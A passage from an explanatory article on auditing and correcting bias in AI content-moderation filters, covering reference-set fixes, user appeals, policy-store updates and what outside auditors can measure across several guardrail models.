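If the new model removes most of the bias, the company should look for gaps in its training examples, such as too few written in dialect. Changing the threshold is quicker, but it helps only if the errors go in the same direction for every group.

If a policy-reading model doesn't apply a good new definition, the company also needs to fix the model. It can give the model one rule at a time, train it on edited policies, or replace it. Rewriting the definition again is unlikely to help much if the model still relies on its earlier training.

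When changing the definition removes most of the measured bias, retraining on the old labels will help less than hoped. In the invented example, the reference set wrongly labels 800 of group A's 10,000 posts as harmful. The old model catches 90% of the posts labeled harmful, so it probably flags about 720 of these. A new model that learned the labels perfectly would flag all 800. Retraining would still help group A overall, because it would end 540 other mistaken flags, but it would reproduce the reference set's bias more closely.

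Raising the threshold is no better. A post that names an organisation on an over-broad list may score close to 1, so the filter would start letting ambiguous threats through before it stopped blocking that post.

The reference set needs separate fixes. Narrower criteria, such as requiring an attack on someone as well as a listed word, can prevent many wrongful flags at once. For named lists, the company should record who added each entry, when, and on what evidence, so that people could question entries such as a tractor manufacturer on a list of terrorists. Entries should also expire unless someone renews them for a stated reason. CalGang's records now expire without new evidence.

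Notifying users and letting them appeal helps find the entries and rules that reviewers missed. A useful notice includes the rule the filter applied. Whoever reviews the appeal then has to consider whether the rule makes sense as well as whether the filter followed it.

*LiSA* (2026) describes one way to use such complaints. The base filter doesn't change, but users' reports of mistakes periodically update a store of policies that guides the filter's decisions. Because the reports can be sparse or wrong, the system applies a broad new policy only when enough evidence supports it. This is much faster than retraining, but groups that report mistakes more often could get their problems fixed first. The company should therefore also check random samples from groups that report less often.

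### What an outside auditor can establish

An outsider without the policy or the labels can estimate f, the flag rate, by submitting a sample of posts, and s by having reviewers judge those posts against the outside standard. In the invented example, f exceeds s by 12 percentage points for group A and by 2 for group B. The outsider could report this 10-point difference but could not split it into 7 points of definition effect and 3 of classifier error without knowing r, the share of posts that count as harmful under the filter's own reference set.

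Even f is hard to estimate for a social media platform, because the posts its filter removed are no longer public. A sample of visible posts would omit much of what the outsider wants to study.

Matched pairs and substitution tests can prove that some classifier error exists, but not how much of the 10 points it explains. If the policy is published, the outsider can estimate r by having people apply it, although the people who labelled the filter's training data may have departed from the policy.

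Moderation systems differ in what an auditor can see. As Chance and Chang explain, WildGuard, an openly available guardrail model, returns a verdict without a category, so its output doesn't show which rule a flag was based on. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category, but the threshold for flagging content is a separate choice. ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail model, takes as input a policy that an auditor can see and edit, but it produces no explanation of its decisions.

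Outsiders cannot test a new definition on a service that does not accept one. *Classification is a RAG problem* had to leave OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and Perspective out of its test because those systems' protected groups could not be changed.

If a model accepts instructions, an outsider can ask it for verdicts without supplying criteria, as Barreto and colleagues did. The answers roughly show the model's default rule. For a closed service, they may also reflect hidden instructions from the provider, so the outsider can't be sure that training produced them.

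A model's explanations can also suggest which rule it applied. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. In its explanations, it identified the quotations but still treated the derogatory words as objectionable. This suggests that it was applying a rule against repeating such words rather than simply misreading the posts. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it received, so an explanation doesn't prove which rule a model applied.

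To measure r properly, an auditor needs the policy, the labelling instructions, and a random sample of posts that includes removed ones. A company that wants to keep these private could let an auditor run the four combinations on its own systems, then publish the gaps and error rates without the posts.
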